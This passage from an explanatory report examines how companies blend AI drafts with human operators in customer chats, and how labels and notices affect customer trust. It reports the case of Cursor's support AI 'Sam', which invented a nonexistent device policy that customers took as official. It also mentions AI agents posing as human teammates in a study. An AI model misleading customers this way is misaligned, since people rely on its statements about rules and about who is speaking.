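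The edit distance between the AI's draft and the sent message is a very weak measure of how carefully someone checked the draft. Changing "€18" to "€54" in message 5 substitutes two characters, so the edit distance is 2. That is 1% of a 200-character message, yet it triples the refund. Rewriting "We are sorry for the trouble" as "We apologise for the inconvenience" changes far more characters but doesn't affect the refund.

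An edit distance of zero is even harder to interpret. The operator sent message 4, the apology, exactly as the AI had drafted it. They may have read the whole complaint, checked the account and decided that the wording was right, or they may have clicked send without reading anything. Candelon and colleagues similarly point out that, among consultants, a self-automator who accepts the first answer and a cyborg who accepts the tenth can look identical in acceptance data.

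The amount of editing can vary for reasons other than care, as medical notes show. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors reviewed notes that software had written after listening to their visits. Among the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. But individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. The software may have suited one specialty better, or some doctors may have had strong views about style.

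Biro and colleagues' simulation gives more direct evidence that editing a draft is different from checking it. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address the error, but only seven to nine sent the draft unedited. So four to eight doctors per draft made edits but left the error in, and a company that counted edits would have recorded them as active reviewers.

A better measure compares how operators handle good and bad drafts. Suppose two operators each review 100 drafts, 10 of which contain an error. One edits 10 drafts and fixes 9 of the errors, while the other edits 40, mostly for style, and fixes only 2.

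To calculate this, the company has to know which drafts were wrong. A supervisor can compare a random sample of sent replies with the customers' accounts, including drafts that operators sent unchanged. The company can also plant errors, as Biro and colleagues did, which is faster because it already knows where the mistakes are. In live chats, the software would have to block any planted error when the operator pressed send, so that no customer received it.

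## How do people react when told who is speaking?

Operators can see which words an AI drafted, but customers can't unless someone tells them. A notice saying who is speaking can change how much customers trust a reply, how they write and how much work reaches the operators. The notice would make little difference if customers could already tell who was speaking.

### Can people tell for themselves?

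Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested this in text chats with 786 participants. Groups of three ranked survival items, wrote something creative or discussed an ethical dilemma. Some groups included one or two AI agents posing as ordinary teammates. Afterwards, participants judged whether each of their teammates was a human or an AI.

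| Actual teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 28% | 56% | 17% |

Participants labeled 31.7% of AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of human teammates. A standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart, d′ ("d-prime"), converts the two rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. Here it is about 0.12. A d′ of zero would mean that participants couldn't tell AI and human teammates apart at all, and zero is within the study's margin of error. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

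A computer could classify the teammates very accurately from their behaviour, so the chats did contain useful clues. People relied on other signs, such as quick, fluent or scripted-sounding replies, which had little to do with who was writing. They also trusted the AI teammates slightly less on average, at 5.22 out of 7 compared with 5.47 for humans. But about half of the agents were set up to disagree with people, and they lowered the average, while the supportive agents scored 5.57.

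Customers in a company's chat window start with different expectations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which 98% of participants who talked to an undisguised chatbot recognised it as one without a label. People seem to be good at identifying an AI when they expect one. In a mixed conversation, that expectation is wrong whenever a human wrote the message.

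People also suspect AI when they are talking to a human. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 WhatsApp conversations at an Indian crisis helpline whose counsellors worked without AI. Clients suspected an AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and in 2.6% in March 2025. Suspicion tended to follow unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long waits. Yan and colleagues' participants, and the customers mentioned earlier who had just come from a chatbot, were instead suspicious of fast replies.

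Some of the helpline's clients may have been reacting to real automated messages, which opened many conversations. The helpline marked these messages clearly, but clients could still have confused them with the counsellor's.

When clients suspected they weren't talking to a human, most counsellors assured them that they were. After that, 55% of clients became less suspicious and 28% moved on. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, 48% moved on, while the rest kept pressing, left or became frustrated. Counsellors chose their own response, so the clients in the two groups may have differed. An operator who is sending AI drafts can't honestly give the same assurance.

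Asking an AI what it is isn't a reliable test either. *Disclosure By Design* (Summerfield, 2026) found that some providers' systems disclose that they are AI considerably more often than others when asked.

### Telling customers about the operators

The strongest evidence from real customers comes from a telecommunications company's chatbot, which Gnewuch and colleagues studied in 2019. The chatbot introduced itself to everyone as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", and the researchers varied only what customers learned about the employees behind it.

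Over two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. One group saw an upfront notice, one was due to see a step-in notice, one was due to see both, and one saw neither. This two-by-two design can separate the effect of each notice from the effect of combining them.

The chatbot gave the upfront notice at the end of its welcome message, telling customers that if it didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". Whenever it couldn't respond, it gave the step-in notice, which began "Unfortunately, I don't know the answer to your question" and included a promise that a human colleague would reply shortly. Customers who didn't get the step-in notice read instead that the chatbot was "currently looking for an answer", although an employee was about to provide it.

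The notices did inform people. In a separate check, 120 people watched a recorded chat and rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed a human had been involved. The average was 1.46 with no notice, 3.76 with the upfront notice and 6.17 with the step-in notice.

| Average per chat | No notice | Upfront only | Step-in only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per customer message | 7.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
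| Function words, such as "the" and "because" | 35.0% | 39.9% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| Employee messages | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Minutes of employee response time | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

After the upfront notice, customers wrote longer messages with more function words, such as "the" and "to". For example, a customer might write "Hello, my latest bill looks wrong. Can you help me?" instead of "wrong bill".

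The step-in notice on its own barely changed these averages. About 38.5% of the customers who were due to see it never did, because no employee joined their chat. The averages also include messages that customers wrote before the notice appeared. Using a statistical model, Gnewuch and colleagues found a significant effect for both notices, but the upfront notice's effect was about twice as large.

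Longer messages created work because natural sentences were harder than keywords for the chatbot to match to a known request. More messages therefore fell below its confidence cut-off and went to employees.

Changes in customers' writing style can't fully explain the increase in employees' workload. With the step-in notice alone, employees sent 38% more messages per chat, although customers' messages were hardly any longer. The main model allowed the notices to affect workload only through writing style, so it couldn't measure other ways they might have affected it. Customers may have kept talking once they knew an employee had arrived, and chats lasted about a minute longer with either notice. Customers who saw the upfront notice were also more likely to ask for an employee, though only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request.

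Gnewuch and colleagues estimated that the extra work raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%. This matches the rise in employee messages per chat, from 0.74 without notices to 1.02 with the step-in notice and 1.26 with both. At the invented price of €3 per human reply used earlier, employees' replies in 10,000 chats would cost €22,200 without notices and €37,800 with both. The total cost of the service would rise by a smaller percentage, because the estimate covers only the human part.

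The researchers found no sign that customers got better answers in return. They scored how fully each chat resolved the problem and found no significant difference between the groups. They had no satisfaction ratings, but they used software to measure the tone of what customers wrote, and those who saw the upfront notice were slightly more negative. Those customers may have felt freer to complain to a person, or been more annoyed at dealing with a chatbot when they knew a person was nearby.

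Gnewuch and colleagues found the same change in writing style in another experiment with 410 people, which used neutral wording such as "if the situation requires". Both earlier notices had mentioned that the chatbot might not know the answer, which could have affected people's writing by making the chatbot look incompetent.

### Wanting to make a good impression

To find out why customers wrote differently, the researchers ran an online experiment with 288 people, who thought they were testing a phone company's new service. Each participant had to ask about an unexpectedly high bill. A chatbot wrote every reply, but it paused once for 50 seconds so that an employee could seem to step in.

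Afterwards, participants rated how concerned they had been about the impression they made. On a seven-point scale, the average was 2.74 without notices, 3.66 with the upfront notice, 3.51 with the step-in notice and 3.54 with both. Their messages also averaged 12.3 words with both notices, compared with 7.1 without notices.

People often behave more politely when they think someone is watching. It seems rude to send a person just two keywords, as one would type into a search box. The upfront notice had this effect even though it only raised the possibility that a human would read the message.

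This concern seems to explain only part of the change. For the upfront notice, 0.065 of the effect on writing style ran through concern about impressions and 0.116 did not, so the concern accounts for a little over a third. Gnewuch and colleagues call this full mediation, meaning that the concern explains the whole effect, because the remainder wasn't statistically significant. But with only about 72 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Participants also rated their concern after the chat, so writing careful messages may have made them more self-conscious, rather than the other way round.

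### Does the extra work survive with language models?

A language model should remove much of the extra work that longer messages caused. The 2019 chatbot did best with short messages like "wrong bill", but a language model can use the details in a full sentence. In the phone bill example, the AI can do more if the customer writes that the bill has been €18 too high for three months despite a promise about the discount. The upfront notice might even reduce takeovers by encouraging people to explain themselves. Gnewuch and colleagues also expected that the effect might fade as chatbots improved.

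Other sources of extra work don't depend on the AI's ability to read long sentences. A customer who learns that employees are available can still ask for one, and a customer who knows an employee has joined can still raise a second problem while the employee is there. Language models may make these sources more important, because the AI can now understand a request for a person in any wording.

The 38% to 70% estimate is therefore a poor forecast for a current system. A company could get a better forecast by repeating the two-by-two experiment with its own AI and counting the takeovers customers asked for separately from those the AI started. Satisfaction ratings, which the 2019 experiment lacked, would show whether customers valued the information enough to justify its cost.

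### Telling customers about the AI

Before language models became common, most research on disclosure examined how customers react when they learn that they are talking to a chatbot. According to Gnewuch and colleagues, Luo and colleagues (2019) found in a field experiment that disclosure reduced purchases, because customers saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In online research, Castelo and colleagues (2023) found that customers rated the service lower because they saw the chatbot as a sign of cost-cutting.

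The results were mixed. In scenarios that Mozafari and colleagues (2022) tested, disclosure reduced trust when the service was critical to the customer, but raised it when the chatbot failed. Grimes and colleagues (2021) found that disclosure lowered people's expectations of the conversation, which made them easier for the chatbot to exceed. *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (2024) found no significant effect in an experiment with 194 people, though a study of that size could miss a small one.

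For AI drafts, the closest evidence comes from medicine. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all of them current or former patients of one American health system. Respondents read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which doctors then checked. Regardless of who had written a reply, the researchers labeled it as written by the clinician, labeled it as written by AI, or left it unlabeled. Because some labels were false, the researchers could measure the effects of the text and the label separately.

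On a five-point satisfaction scale, replies written by AI scored 0.30 points higher than replies written by doctors. Replies labelled as AI scored 0.13 points lower than replies labelled as human and 0.09 points lower than unlabelled replies. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label depended on who wrote the reply, so the two effects can roughly be added. A correctly labelled AI reply should score about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled doctor's reply.

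The seriousness of the topic didn't clearly change how people reacted to the label, even when the topic was possible cancer. But these were hypothetical messages in late 2023, and someone waiting for their own scan results might react more strongly. The AI's replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, so part of their advantage may have come from doctors writing briefly.

The label also affects how people respond to emotional support. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who described emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to humans. People found those replies more empathetic and supportive than the others, and felt better after reading them.

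*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labeled. This is compatible with the result from Rubin and colleagues, who used AI text throughout and so measured only the label's effect. With accurate labels, the AI's better wording can make up for the penalty from its label.

High ratings for an AI also don't mean that people will choose it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this pattern, and Rubin and colleagues likewise found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. A company's customers could rate its AI's apologies highly and still wish they had waited for a person.

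### "AI wrote this" and "AI helped"

Most of these experiments compared an AI with a human, but a blended message comes from both. The evidence is mixed on whether customers mind a blended message when an operator has checked it.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors learned that a firm had used it in advertisements, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Trust still fell when people learned that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output, which is how a company would describe an AI draft that a human had approved.

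By contrast, an experiment with research summaries found that a small amount of AI help did no harm. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that Akpinar and colleagues compared summaries labelled with different amounts of human and AI work. Readers gave the highest clarity ratings to summaries that a human had written and an AI had edited, and the lowest quality and trust ratings to those that an AI had written entirely. Both this result and Schilke and Reimann's could be right, because these readers were judging a text, while Schilke and Reimann asked how much people trusted whoever had used the AI.

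Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the supposed author of a text, then told them that anywhere from 0% to 100% of it came from AI. AI had actually written all the texts, with light human corrections. The higher the stated share, the more people lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability.

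The participants' comments suggest that they were more accepting of AI when its stated share of a text was below half. Of the 183 comments that treated the AI as an acceptable assistant, 68% concerned such texts. Of the 103 that complained about a lack of human effort, 75% concerned texts with a stated AI share of half or more. But one participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed just 10% of it.

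Trust, care and likability fell most for personal messages. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a consistent finding that people see the sender of a greeting, thanks or an apology as less warm when the message carries an AI label. In the phone bill example, the label would probably hurt message 4, the apology, more than message 5, the refund, because the customer can check whether the €54 arrives but can't check whether the apology is sincere.

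Rubin and colleagues found a similar reaction even when replies were attributed to humans. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with the replies found them less empathetic and supportive. The researchers hadn't prompted this suspicion, so disliking a reply may have made participants more likely to suspect AI.

Like edit distance, a percentage doesn't show who made the important decision in a blended message. Patients seem to prefer a description that keeps the human in charge. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their respondents to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, ranked first by a third of them, presented the doctor as the author, "with the support of automated tools". The researchers didn't test whether this wording raised satisfaction, and a reader could take "automated tools" to mean a spellchecker.

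### Trust in the message, the operator and the company

A customer can believe a reply and still think less of the person who sent it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which labelling a text as AI-assisted didn't change how much people trusted its quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. The small drops in the patient survey were in satisfaction with an exchange, so they don't show whether patients would also have thought less of their doctor.

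Customers may therefore blame an operator for a decision that the company made. If the company requires staff to use AI drafts and labels every message, customers may see an operator as lazy even when that operator checks each draft carefully. They might assign blame more fairly if the label named the company's system instead of the operator's choice, but that is only a guess.

Customers may also judge the company. Castelo and colleagues' finding about cost-cutting concerns the firm's motives, and the investors Schilke and Reimann studied had less trust in firms, rather than in individual employees. A customer who thinks the company uses AI to save money may trust the company less even after getting the right refund.

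Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, meaning whether people see the work as done in the proper way. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they write that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. If that is the reason, the loss could shrink as AI drafts become ordinary, though they say it is unclear whether this will happen. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, but Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent AI users trusted people less after they disclosed using it.

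Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and staged tasks, in which participants have little reason to care about the answer. Real customers might mind less once their problem is solved, or more if their money is at stake. The field evidence doesn't settle this. Luo and colleagues measured purchases from an older kind of chatbot, Gnewuch and colleagues disclosed the human rather than the AI, and the fall in ratings on Taobao can't be attributed to disclosure because it is unclear what customers knew.

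### Is it worse to be found out?

Not disclosing who is speaking avoids the drawbacks of disclosure only as long as nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's use of AI. In Gnewuch and colleagues' online experiment, most participants said they would want to know about human involvement. Participants also predicted that they would feel fooled and lose trust in the company if they discovered it later.

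Let *D* be the trust a company loses by disclosing who is speaking, *F* the trust it loses if it stays silent and someone exposes it, and *r* the chance of exposure. A company that stays silent loses *rF* on average, so disclosing loses less trust when *r* > *D*/*F*. If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, staying silent loses less trust only when the chance of exposure is below 50%.

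The chance of being found out may be tiny for a single message, but one leaked screenshot can expose the practice to every customer. If each conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of public exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in 20,000 conversations would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. A large company should therefore expect to be found out eventually, even if each operator reasonably expects not to be.

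Not saying who is speaking can also reduce trust, even if the use of AI is never exposed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mixture of AI and human work. A conversation with handoffs is such a mixture, so people may still distrust a message that a human operator wrote entirely. Akpinar and colleagues found that readers of unlabeled summaries speculated about who had written them, and that a label ended the speculation and increased trust. This conflicts with Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it.

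*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers thought disclosing AI use was more necessary than writers did. The gap widened when the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, because readers then thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less necessary. An operator who sends an AI draft without much thought may therefore see no need to disclose it when the customer would most want to know.

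The best-known case of alleged concealment involves Koko, an American online service where people give each other emotional support. Its co-founder Rob Morris announced in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support written with GPT-3. Helpers could edit, send or reject the AI's drafts, according to Gizmodo, and the test produced 30,000 messages before Koko stopped it after a few days.

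Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes Morris as writing that people rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. But Morris added that the approach stopped working when people found out a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them.

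Morris disputed this. He told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the AI's role when people joined and had labeled each AI-assisted message as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* also reports that Morris issued several clarifications after the backlash.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions. If recipients saw the notice from the start, they gave high ratings to messages that disclosed AI help, which would be encouraging for blended messages. If they learned about the AI only later, the case suggests that finding out can spoil support that people had valued. Morris's posts don't include ratings from before and after people learned, so they don't show which happened. Either way, Koko faced a public backlash, much of it from people who had never received one of the messages.

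## How should a change of speaker be shown?

A company that wants customers to know who is speaking can tell them at the start of the chat, at each handoff or on every message. It can also give the AI and the human operators different names, pictures or voices. Google Business Messages, which let people chat with companies from places such as Google Maps, combined several of these signals until Google phased it out in July 2024.

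### Where each signal works and where it fails

An upfront notice takes one sentence and reaches the customer before anything can go wrong, but it describes only what might happen later. In the telecommunications study, an upfront notice left people unsure whether a human had taken part, while a step-in notice made them nearly certain. An upfront notice is also easy to forget, and a customer who reopens the chat the next day may never scroll back to it.

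A step-in notice marks the point where a human takes over. Google's *Handoff from bot to live agent* told companies to send one event before a human's first message and another when the human left. Customers would know when they could ask more complicated questions. Without the second event, they might keep asking them after the human had left.

If a step-in notice appears as soon as the AI asks for an operator, the customer may write to someone who hasn't arrived. In Google's sample conversation, the bot says only that it will pass the problem along when somebody is free, and the "joined" event comes once an employee is available. Even a well-timed notice doesn't show whether the operator writes her own messages, and a customer who reads that Jane Doe has joined will probably assume that she does.

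A label on every message stays visible when the customer scrolls back or takes a screenshot. Google's *Representative* page shows that Google's format required each message to carry a sender type, either bot or human. Bot messages appeared with a small icon. But imiconnect's *Google Business Messages* guide defined the sender as whoever "composes a particular message", which doesn't work well when the AI drafts messages for an operator. By that definition, the apology in message 4 needs a bot label, even though an operator decided to send it. Message 5 had two composers, and the format had no sender type for that case.

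Labelling some messages also affects how people see the unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of which had AI-made or AI-altered images. Some participants saw warning labels on three of those six. The labels made those three images seem less authentic by 0.27 standard deviations, and made unlabelled images seem more authentic by about a fifth as much. Most of the images were political, so the size of the effect may differ in a chat.

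If a company labels only some of its AI messages, it can mislead customers who assume that a human wrote every unlabeled message. Suppose an AI writes 50 of 100 messages and the software labels 40 of those 50. Of the 60 unlabeled messages, 10 come from the AI, so the assumption is wrong one time in six.

Names and pictures are easier to notice than a small icon, but they only hint at who is speaking. In Google's format, the name was optional. Google did not allow pictures of the actual employee and asked for logos or fictional illustrations instead. A customer might guess that a person had joined when "Hello World Agent" became "Jane Doe", but the name is an unreliable clue if the company gives its AI a human name.

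A phone call can't show a label next to each sentence, so the caller depends on voices and announcements. A new voice shows that something has changed, but a good synthetic voice can pass for a second employee. In one of the debt collection experiments, borrowers didn't know they were talking to an AI. An announcement such as "You're now speaking with our AI assistant again" is clearer, though the caller hears it once and can't look it up later. If an operator reads an AI draft aloud, the caller can't tell from the voice that an AI wrote it.

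The European Union's voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content calls for an audible disclaimer where people can't see a label, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. That part of the code covers deepfakes and published text, not phone support, but callers can't see a label either.

### An AI called Sam

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company's support address and quickly got a reply from "Sam", an AI, which wrote that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", though no such policy existed.

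The user did not suspect that Sam was an AI, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). After the user posted about Sam's reply on Reddit, others took it as official confirmation of a new policy that would have disrupted the work of programmers who use several machines. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, eWeek reported, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* entry mentions reports that some did. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy."

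Truell later wrote on the forum Hacker News that Cursor now clearly labels the AI responses it uses in email support. The AI still answers those emails first.

A label alone might not have stopped people from believing the reply. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message moved their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and telling them that an AI had written it didn't make it less persuasive. Customers may trust a company's own account of its rules more than a stranger's argument about public policy.

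But an honest label instead of the name "Sam" would have given the user a reason to ask for a human before treating the answer as final. The reports describe a single email exchange rather than a handoff, but users could be misled in the same way at a handback if the AI carried on under an operator's name.

### What should a label describe?

A company can label messages by how they were written, label them by who is responsible for them, or use labels only when the customer would otherwise be misled. These three approaches lead to the same labeling for some messages in the phone bill example and different labeling for others.

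One argument for labelling messages by how they were written is the evidence that operators miss many of the mistakes in AI drafts and often send drafts unchanged. Customers should therefore know when they may need to check a message themselves, and a plain "human" label would hide that. Labelling by origin is also the easiest approach to apply consistently, because the software can record which words came from the AI and nobody has to judge how carefully the operator read them.

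Others would label a message by who is responsible for it, because a customer who has been promised €54 mainly needs to know who stands behind the promise. Operators were sending prepared replies long before language models, and nobody expected them to be labelled "template". On this view, an operator who can reject a draft takes responsibility for it by sending it. Calling it an AI message could make a firm commitment look provisional and give the operator an excuse not to read it.

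That argument is weaker when the operator has seven seconds and a one-click send button. It also needs a small correction. The company has final responsibility for every message in the example, so a label naming the party with final responsibility would always be the same. To be useful, the label has to name whoever decided to send the message.

The third approach is to notify customers only when they would otherwise have a false belief that matters. Most customers want their refund and aren't interested in how the company drafted the reply. If every message carries a label, people may stop reading labels and miss the one that shows the human has handed the conversation back to the AI. More notices can also mean more work for operators, as the telecommunications company found.

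The company has to guess whether its customers are misled, and it saves money and embarrassment by guessing that they aren't. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* describes a similar mismatch, in which writers tend not to disclose their use of AI even though readers expect them to.

| Message | How it was written | Who answers for it | Only where the customer would be misled |
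|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (discount ended) | AI | Company's AI system | No label if the upfront notice was clear |
| 4 (apology) | AI, sent by the operator | Operator | Perhaps a label, because the words may seem personal |
| 5 (€54 refund) | AI, with the amount changed by the operator | Operator | No label |
| 6 (money by Friday) | Operator | Operator | No label after a step-in notice |
| 8 (reply about the date) | AI | Company's AI system | A notice that the AI is answering again |

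The three approaches differ mainly on messages 4 and 5. Labelling by origin puts the AI first in both, although the operator made the important decision in message 5. Labelling by responsibility treats both as the operator's, even if the operator never read the apology. The third approach might label the apology but not the refund, because a customer who values an apology may care whether a person wrote it, while the refund is worth €54 regardless of who typed the message.

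Customers have two questions that a single label can't answer. While typing, they need to know who will read and can act on their next message. Afterwards, they may want to know where a sentence came from. A company can always display the answer to the first question and make the answer to the second available with one tap.

### "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "reviewed by a person"

People take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes a study in which the label made readers sceptical of headlines only when it was left undefined or was defined as a large role for AI. "AI-generated" therefore suits messages 2 and 8, but it would mislead the customer about message 5, where the operator set the amount.

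Readers respond better to "AI-assisted" than to "AI-generated". *Are all uses of AI created equal* (2026) showed 415 Americans a short item about a clothing trend and varied the word that described AI's role. On a seven-point scale, the item's credibility averaged 3.85 with "AI-generated", 4.41 with "AI-assisted" and 5.03 with "AI-influenced". A footnote explained each term, and even the "AI-generated" version was described as edited by a human. The label had no clear effect on the publisher's credibility. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, the researchers were surprised that knowing about AI made so little difference to people's judgements.

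The friendliest word for a speaker can make people less careful. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 online comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no label. All participants rated the same comments, which people had written with AI assistance.

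| Label | Logic of the faulty comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Participants rated the comments without faults about the same under every label. For faulty comments, "human with AI assistance" raised the rating by almost a point compared with no label, while "AI" barely changed it. So the two labels that put a human first made people less alert, while the AI label didn't make them more alert. Participants who saw those two labels also finished about three minutes sooner.

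The customer is the last person who can catch a wrong refund before accepting it. If the operator had missed the error in message 5 and sent €18, a label such as "written by our staff with AI assistance" might have made the customer less likely to object. However, the customer would know their own bill, whereas participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were judging strangers' arguments.

Word order matters because people infer from it whose ideas they are reading. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that a human had refined. Neither label describes message 4, where the operator decided that the company should apologise but left all the wording to the AI. The first label fits message 5 slightly better than message 4 because the operator chose the amount, but the AI still did far more than polish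 the operator's idea.

"Reviewed by a person" sounds reassuring and leaves open whose ideas are being presented. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, tested similar wording on 40 news readers. Some articles had a one-line disclosure, such as one saying that an AI tool had largely generated the article. Others had a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks and mentioned human review, in one case describing the content as "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human journalist before publication".

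Trust fell only with the longer disclosures, even though they mentioned review. They also listed more uses of AI, which gave readers more to worry about, so the experiment can't show the effect of "reviewed" by itself. Both kinds of disclosure made people more likely to check an article's source, which is what a Cursor customer needed to do. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to open the details.

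In a chat, "sent by Maria" is a safer label than "reviewed by Maria". The software records that an operator pressed send, so the company can support "sent" for every message. It doesn't record whether the operator checked the account or even read the draft, and on a busy evening they may not have.

Icons still need careful wording alongside them, because they can mislead people about how much the AI did. In *More Human or More AI*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people news articles with four kinds of disclosure, including a text statement and a timeline of person and robot icons showing who did each step. The researchers judged the text least effective at conveying the collaboration, but the icon timeline made people see more AI involvement in articles that a journalist had mostly written. Another timeline, arranged by task, made mostly AI-written articles seem more human.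 A chat with a person or robot icon on every message looks much like the icon timeline, so it might also exaggerate the AI's part.

The first draft of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* required a distinction between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content, but the final version of June 2026 dropped it, according to Freshfields. The final code still offers three optional icons, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*: one for fully AI-generated content, one for partly modified content and a basic marker. In user tests across several countries, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice than those without. A chat label should therefore use words too.

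### Labels that software can read

A company may also want to attach the information to the message itself, so that it stays with the text when someone copies it elsewhere. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, publishes a list of "digital source types" for this purpose. One type covers media created by a trained AI model. In 2023 the council added another for composites that contain AI-made parts, as IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting outpainting* announced. The council had images in mind, such as a photograph in which AI has filled in a missing corner.

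The composite type could describe message 5, but software doesn't always offer it for text. Google's *DigitalSourceType*, which applies the IPTC scheme to text, has only two real choices: a model created the text, or it didn't. For message 4, "created by a trained model" accurately describes the words, but the IPTC list has no term for the operator's decision to send them. IPTC explains that its terms describe only how someone made something, not what they intended.

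Content credentials can hold more detail. They are signed records of how a file was made and edited, based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signature lets software detect whether anyone has since altered the record or the content. The record can be embedded in a photograph's file, but a chat message is usually just a string of characters, with nowhere to embed it.

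According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, C2PA's specification has three methods for embedding the record in text, and the one for plain text turns it into invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain this method in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between versions of a visible character. A byte of computer data also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one value.

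Constable and Hadley point out that this breaks Unicode's rules for using the selectors. A 3,000-byte record would also add about 3,000 invisible characters to a 200-character reply, and any chat app that removes unusual characters would destroy the record. The C2PA specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible, according to docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*. C2PA also allows companies to keep the record in a separate store, which makes more sense for a chat that already runs on the company's own system.

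Watermarks, hidden patterns in the AI's choice of words, won't fill the gap either. The EU code doesn't require them for texts under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and most chat replies are much shorter. A customer reading message 4 also wouldn't see a watermark or hidden credential unless the chat window turned it into a visible label.

### Notices for the phone bill conversation

The notices below always show on screen which person or system is in control. The customer can tap a sender's name to see where each message came from. "Maria" is the operator.

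| When | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Before message 1 | "You're chatting with our AI assistant. An employee may take over. Employees sometimes use AI to draft replies." |
| Message 2 | Sender: "AI assistant" |
| After message 3 | "We're finding an employee to look into the promise about your discount. Until someone joins, the AI assistant will answer." |
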